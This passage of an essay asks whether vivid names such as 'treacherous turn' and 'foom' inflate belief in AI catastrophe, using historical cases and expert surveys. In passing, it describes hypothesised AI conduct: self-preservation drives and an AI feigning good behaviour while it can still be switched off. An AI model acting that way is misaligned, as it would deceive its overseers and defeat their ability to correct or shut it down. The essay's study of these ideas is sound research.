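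Later studies of nuclear winter differed on how severe it would be. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and found that a large nuclear war could cool the planet by an average of 7 to 8 °C for years. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, modeled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would reach the upper atmosphere than Robock's group had estimated. The main disagreement is over how much smoke burning cities would produce and how high it would rise.

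Scientists revised their estimates of nuclear winter down and up while the name stayed the same, so the name did not stop them from responding to evidence. It may have helped that the name, unlike "treacherous turn," makes clear that the claim is conditional, since readers know a nuclear war has to happen first.

Researchers can test parts of the nuclear winter hypothesis without a nuclear war, for example by studying smoke from large forest fires. Laboratory tests of deception in AI systems might do the same for the treacherous turn, but it is harder to judge how closely a weak AI resembles a strong one than how closely smoke from a forest fire resembles smoke from a nuclear war.

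### Kessler syndrome

In 1978 the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais predicted that satellites would collide and that the fragments would hit other satellites, creating more fragments. They thought a belt of debris could begin to form around the Earth before the end of the century. Kessler credited the name "Kessler syndrome" to John Gabbard, who tracked broken-up satellites for the North American air defense command, and journalists helped to spread it.

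Later evidence has mostly supported the prediction. In 2006 two NASA scientists calculated that collisions would eventually produce debris faster than the atmosphere could remove it, even if nobody launched another satellite. In 2009 an American communications satellite collided with a dead Russian one over Siberia, leaving about two thousand pieces large enough to track. Although this did not amount to a cascade, it was the kind of collision the prediction depends on.

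The popular meaning of the name changed in the meantime. Kessler expected the cascade to take decades, and in 2009 he complained that he had never meant one lasting only days or months. In the 2013 film *Gravity*, debris destroys one spacecraft after another within hours. A viewer who takes this to be the Kessler syndrome might worry far too much about the near future, or might see that satellites are still working and decide that the whole idea is a myth.

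At least among the space agencies that simulate debris and set rules for disposing of old satellites, belief in the slow cascade seems to be based on evidence. The mistaken belief in a sudden cascade probably comes more from the film than from the word "syndrome". The terms "treacherous turn" and "foom" could change meaning in the same way, and we could then infer little about someone's view of the original argument from their confidence in the popular version.

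### Disease X

In February 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) put "Disease X" on a list of priorities for medical research, next to real diseases such as Ebola. The name stood for the possibility that a pathogen not yet known to infect people might cause a serious international epidemic. Most names for catastrophes single out one possibility, but Disease X covers the whole category of unidentified ones. It reminded planners to spend money on measures that would help against almost any new infection, such as faster ways of making vaccines.

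When COVID-19 appeared less than two years after the WHO listed Disease X, some scientists called it the first Disease X. The virus was new, but the list already included two diseases caused by other coronaviruses, so it is debatable whether COVID-19 fell outside the named possibilities. Either way, events soon justified anyone who had taken the threat of an unknown disease more seriously because of the list.

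Some people mistook Disease X, a placeholder name, for an actual pathogen. Before a discussion of Disease X at the World Economic Forum in January 2024, people on social media claimed that powerful figures were planning to release it. Late that year, newspapers used the name for an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The reporters were right that doctors had not yet identified the cause, but the name made it sound as though an expected new plague had arrived. Investigators later found mainly malaria and ordinary respiratory infections, made worse by malnutrition.

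Disease X is the clearest example of reification among the four cases, because some people believed in a specific thing that the name had never referred to. The WHO had chosen a name that strongly suggests the disease is unknown, so a careful name is evidently not enough to prevent the mistake. But people who believed in a plot to release Disease X probably distrusted the WHO already, and might have attached the same suspicion to some other word.

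### The limits of these comparisons

Hand-picked historical cases can't show how often named catastrophes turn out to be real, because whoever picks them already knows how they turned out. Nuclear winter and the Kessler syndrome make naming look fairly harmless, because researchers later found serious evidence for both. A critic could instead choose "the population bomb." Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book of that name predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, far more than famine killed.

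The names that people have forgotten are also missing. *Twilight at Noon*, by Paul Crutzen and John Birks, described smoke darkening the sky after a nuclear war a year before Sagan's group did, but its title never became the usual name for anything. Hundreds of other warnings may have had names that nobody repeated, and those warnings may never have persuaded their readers. If people tend to repeat names for dangers they already find believable, the famous names will be attached to widely believed dangers even if names have no influence on belief.

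These histories cover decades and dangers that nobody had seen, but none of them shows what the same people would have believed without the name. Grey goo also had a frightening story behind it, and a bestselling novelist and a prince helped spread the idea. Drexler could only guess how the public would have reacted to a duller term. The experiments on storms and heatwaves do have a comparison group, but they last a few minutes and concern dangers that everyone has heard of.

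## What surveys show about names and AI risk credences

Unlike the experiments on storms and heatwaves, these surveys are about AI, but they usually don't compare people who saw a name with people who didn't. Respondents who know the names also differ from the others in what they have read, where they work and how worried they already were.

### Knowing a term and fearing the risk

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew certain technical terms and what they believed about the dangers of AI. One of the terms was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with different goals would seek similar means, such as self-preservation. Arguments for the treacherous turn often rely on this idea, because an AI that wants to keep existing has a reason to behave well while people can still switch it off. But the term refers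 to a tendency rather than an event, and Field did not ask about the treacherous turn, foom or the sharp left turn.

Experts who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, which means familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. An expert whose familiarity was one standard deviation above average would typically rate their agreement about a quarter of a point lower on a five-point scale. With so few participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to −0.05.

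Many experts expected the danger without knowing the term for it. About 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, although 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. At least 14% of the participants, or more than a quarter of those who expected such drives, must therefore belong to both groups. They may have picked up the idea from a film, or from an article that used other words.

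Field's abstract states that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37% had heard of it.

The correlation could exist even if the term itself influenced nobody. People usually learn a phrase like "instrumental convergence" from a paper or talk that argues for the idea, so those who know the term have probably met the arguments too. Field favors an explanation of this kind, suggesting that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, the extra concern among people who know the term comes from the arguments, and whether it is a correction or a mistake depends on whether those arguments are good.

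Concern can also come before the vocabulary. A researcher who starts to worry about AI will read about it and pick up the terms.

The low response rate may also have exaggerated the relationship. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. If researchers who know the term and consider it nonsense tended to delete the email, the survey would include too few people who know the term and aren't worried. That could create a correlation that doesn't exist among AI experts in general.

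A few safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship program, may account for much of the correlation. On average, they rated their agreement that the risks are overstated at 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They made up only 9% of the participants who gave their occupation, and their averages seem to come from seven people. But a group that small can produce a correlation of −0.23 if nearly all its members know the term well and most other participants don't.

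Another term in the survey, "scalable oversight," provides a rough check because it names a remedy. It refers to methods for supervising AIs that are more capable than people. Among experts who knew the term well or fairly well, only 15% agreed that people can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The name of a remedy seems unlikely to make a danger feel more real, and might even be reassuring. The difference is easier to explain if knowing either term is simply a sign of having read the literature on AI safety.

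Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. One was a vivid story about the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and another was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the contrasting texts drew similar reactions. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, reached the questions after the reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Because the texts differed in author, argument and tone, the results can't show what effect a name would have.

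### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the anonymous answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

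They asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer, chosen from seven ranges, rose from 40–60% before the event to 60–80% afterward. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the middle of each range. But most people (54 of 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

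| How much people had heard about AI risk before | People | Chose a higher range | Chose a lower range | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Critics of named scenarios would expect newcomers to change their credences most because the vocabulary is new to them, but anyone who thinks people respond to arguments would expect the same, because the arguments are new to them too. The audience heard the arguments and objections together with an alarming book title and the speaker's manner, and no group heard the same talk without the names. Kestin and Soares also point out that people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous poll.

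The answers from before the event are more informative about names. People who had heard a great deal about AI risk did not give significantly higher estimates than people who had heard only a little. If long exposure to terms like "foom" steadily raised credence, the first group should have started out more pessimistic. But everyone surveyed had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and newcomers who do so are probably already worried, so a comparison with newcomers who stayed home might have given a quite different result.

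Newcomers also became more confident in their own estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 points for the whole audience. This is a little closer to step 3 of the critics' argument, the feeling that an event is established, although someone can be very confident in an estimate as low as 10%.

### One question in different words

The research group AI Impacts has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2022 it asked some respondents for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It asked others for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same thing. Every catastrophe that fits the second description also fits the first, yet the median answer was 5% for the general question and 10% for the narrower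 one.

This looks like the conjunction fallacy, the mistake the forecasters made about Poland. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, found the result odd but cautioned that different people had answered the two questions and that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so if 51% of one group say 5% or less and 49% of another group do, the first median will be 5% and the second may be 10%, even though the groups hardly differ.

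*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the same medians, 5% and 10%, for the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants, almost four times as many as in 2022. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey assigned the versions of the question at random, so the difference cannot come from more worried researchers choosing one of them. Rounding may still exaggerate it, but chance is a less likely explanation now that two surveys have found the gap. Neither version contained a name like "treacherous turn", so a few plain words about how the catastrophe would happen may have been enough to raise people's estimates.

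Other small changes in wording had bigger effects. In the journal version of the same paper, Grace and colleagues report that researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines will outperform people at every possible task by 2047. But when AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over all occupations, researchers gave dates decades later. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the two answers are hard to reconcile.

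Changing the answer format had the largest effect of all, in an experiment that Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. People who answered with a percentage gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100. When the researchers instead asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

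AI Impacts doubts that its own 5% figure is an illusion of this kind. Someone who means one in a million but feels they should give a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%. Many researchers also gave answers well above 5%, and it would be strange if those were all attempts to express a tiny number. As far as AI Impacts knows, nobody has replicated the effect. The low figure may also be misleading, because the lightning example gave people a sense of what sort of answer to expect.

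Whichever format is better, the experiment suggests that many people have no definite credence in human extinction until somebody asks for one. This makes any effect of a name harder to measure. If a name doubled everyone's estimates, a rise from 5% to 10% would be easy to notice, but a rise from 1 in 15 million to 1 in 7.5 million would not show up on a percentage scale.

### Questions that name no scenario

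In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The question described the catastrophe in plain words, so the experts should have given low estimates if belief in an AI catastrophe depends on catchy names. The table shows their median answers, from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

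| If AI progress up to 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant to human workers) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts gave substantial probabilities to an event that the question defined only by its cause, death toll and date. Their estimates also depended heavily on what they assumed about progress over the next few years. Forecasters wrote that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. The 10% figure applies only if progress is rapid, so an expert who wasn't sure about that would give a lower overall estimate.

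However, these experts already knew some of the names. Someone who has read about the treacherous turn might think of it when a question mentions a catastrophe that AI causes directly. So although the questions contained no names, we can't infer from the panel's answers what people would believe if nobody had ever coined one.

The institute also asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median probability given was 62% among AI experts and 35% among the general public. It was highest, at 70%, among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Forecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Most of the forecasters evidently took these dangers seriously even though neither has a famous name like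 "foom".

People who have hardly thought about advanced AI are a useful comparison, because few of them can have learned the specialists' vocabulary. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" (the subject had come up in conversation a few times) gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as for all the researchers together. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates.

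This is some of the best survey evidence against a large effect of names on AI researchers. But even a researcher who has barely considered the subject has probably seen films and headlines about it. The "somewhat higher" estimates are consistent with a small effect, though the people who gave them also had more time to come across good arguments.

AI researchers rarely mention catastrophe when they describe their worries in their own words. In the summer of 2024, University College London surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers, and only 3% mentioned existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI (Tech Brew, 2025). This is consistent with the median of 5%, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about misinformation, which is already here. But it suggests that most researchers aren't constantly thinking about the famous scenarios.

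### Seven years at 5%

If names raised people's credences substantially, average estimates should have risen as the names spread. An early point of comparison is *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, a few years after the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate and shortly before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* introduced the treacherous turn. The experts expected high-level machine intelligence to lead to superintelligence in less than 30 years. That is much slower than the days or years Yudkowsky had in mind, so the word "foom" had evidently not persuaded most experts to expect such a fast transition.

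AI Impacts has asked almost the same questions in each of its surveys, which makes them more useful for tracking changes. In 2016, two years after *Superintelligence*, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction was 5%. It was still 5% in 2022, the year Soares coined "sharp left turn", and in 2023. AI Impacts added a general question about extinction or disempowerment in 2022, and the median answer was also 5% in both 2022 and 2023.

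Researchers did change their minds about timelines. In a post on the 2023 results, AI Impacts reported that the expected time until human-level AI had fallen by one to five decades since the previous year, depending on the question. The median risk estimate stayed the same over that year, and over several years in which Soares and Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, became much better known.

These steady medians are weaker evidence against the critics than they seem. Respondents mostly answer in round numbers, so an increase from 5% to 6% would probably not show up. Many of the researchers may never have learned the names, in which case the names could not have affected them. The median would also stay the same if only the most worried researchers became more worried, for example if a tenth of all researchers went from 20% to 60%.

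The people who use the names most give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. But people who think the risk is high are more likely to work on it. The answers also ranged from 5% to 95%, although nearly everyone there must have known the same names for years.

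### What forecasters say changed their minds

Some forecasters publish their reasons when they change their estimates. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the arrival of advanced AI. They all now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

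Lifland and colleagues named a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, as the biggest single reason for the change. METR estimated that AI progress at the company Anthropic was about twice as fast as it used to be, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. From this, they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. An outcome that unlikely under a model is a good reason to revise it.

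The group's earlier revision had similar causes. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward the date when they expected an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he now estimated that the length of the coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 4 months, instead of every 5.5. He had also lowered his estimate of how long those tasks needed to be, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. An impression is less exact than a measurement, so a forecaster's existing picture of the future can influence the result more.

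Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew on the same METR report to conclude that Anthropic had probably crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is overall progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected reactions from other people who were reconsidering their forecasts after the report and from many skeptics. Among those reconsidering was Paul Christiano, who had defined slow and fast takeoff in 2018 and now saw a risk of an AI takeover within a year.

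All these forecasters had known the word "foom" for years, so the word alone cannot explain why they changed their estimates in 2026. The METR report was new, and it was relevant because an AI that speeds up AI research is the first part of what Yudkowsky described in 2008. People can now measure some of that process, though nobody has seen the very fast rise that "foom" refers to.

A familiar name could still affect how forecasters interpret new evidence. Someone who already has the idea of an intelligence explosion may see a company's figure as the start of one, while another person would attribute it to a good year. The full title of the November post continues "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", with the definite article that critics complain about. The forecasters might not notice this influence. Likewise, in some experiments on common labels, most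 participants could not report that common use had swayed them.

These revisions also mostly concern when powerful AI will arrive, not whether it will cause a catastrophe. A person could expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 and still think it very unlikely that they would turn against people.

### How large the effect would have to be

The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median member of the Harvard audience gave about 50% before the talk. The questions differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but the gap gives a rough idea of how large an effect a name would need to have to be the main reason some people are so much more worried than others.

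Going from a probability of 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 50% (odds of 1 to 1) multiplies the odds by 19. To justify that change, a reader would need evidence that is 19 times as likely when the catastrophe is coming as when it isn't. That is a little more than four bits, the unit Yudkowsky used to measure evidence.

| Change in credence | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | 1.2 |
| 5% to 10% | 2.1 |
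| 5% to 25% | 6.3 |
| 5% to 50% | 19 |

The only label experiment described earlier that measured probabilities from 0 to 100% found much smaller effects. When a doctor in the story diagnosed "depression" instead of a "medical condition", participants' odds that the person had depression rose by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5. An effect of that size would raise a 5% estimate to 6% or 7%. Raising it to 50% would take seven or eight effects at the upper end of that range, all in the same direction and with no overlap.

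This comparison may underestimate how much a name can change beliefs about AI. Someone whose estimate of the chance of human extinction could be either 5% or 1 in 15 million, depending on how a researcher asks, might be easier to influence than someone judging whether a person has a common illness. But the comparison could also overestimate the effect, because part of the rise in the depression experiment came from the doctor's authority rather than the word.

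None of these surveys directly tested an AI scenario with and without its name. AI Impacts randomly varied its questions, but it compared one plain description with another. Field randomly assigned readings that differed in far more than vocabulary, and all the Harvard participants heard the same talk. The surveys make it hard to believe that names account for most of the concern about AI, but they could all have missed a shift in credence from 5% to 6% or 7%.
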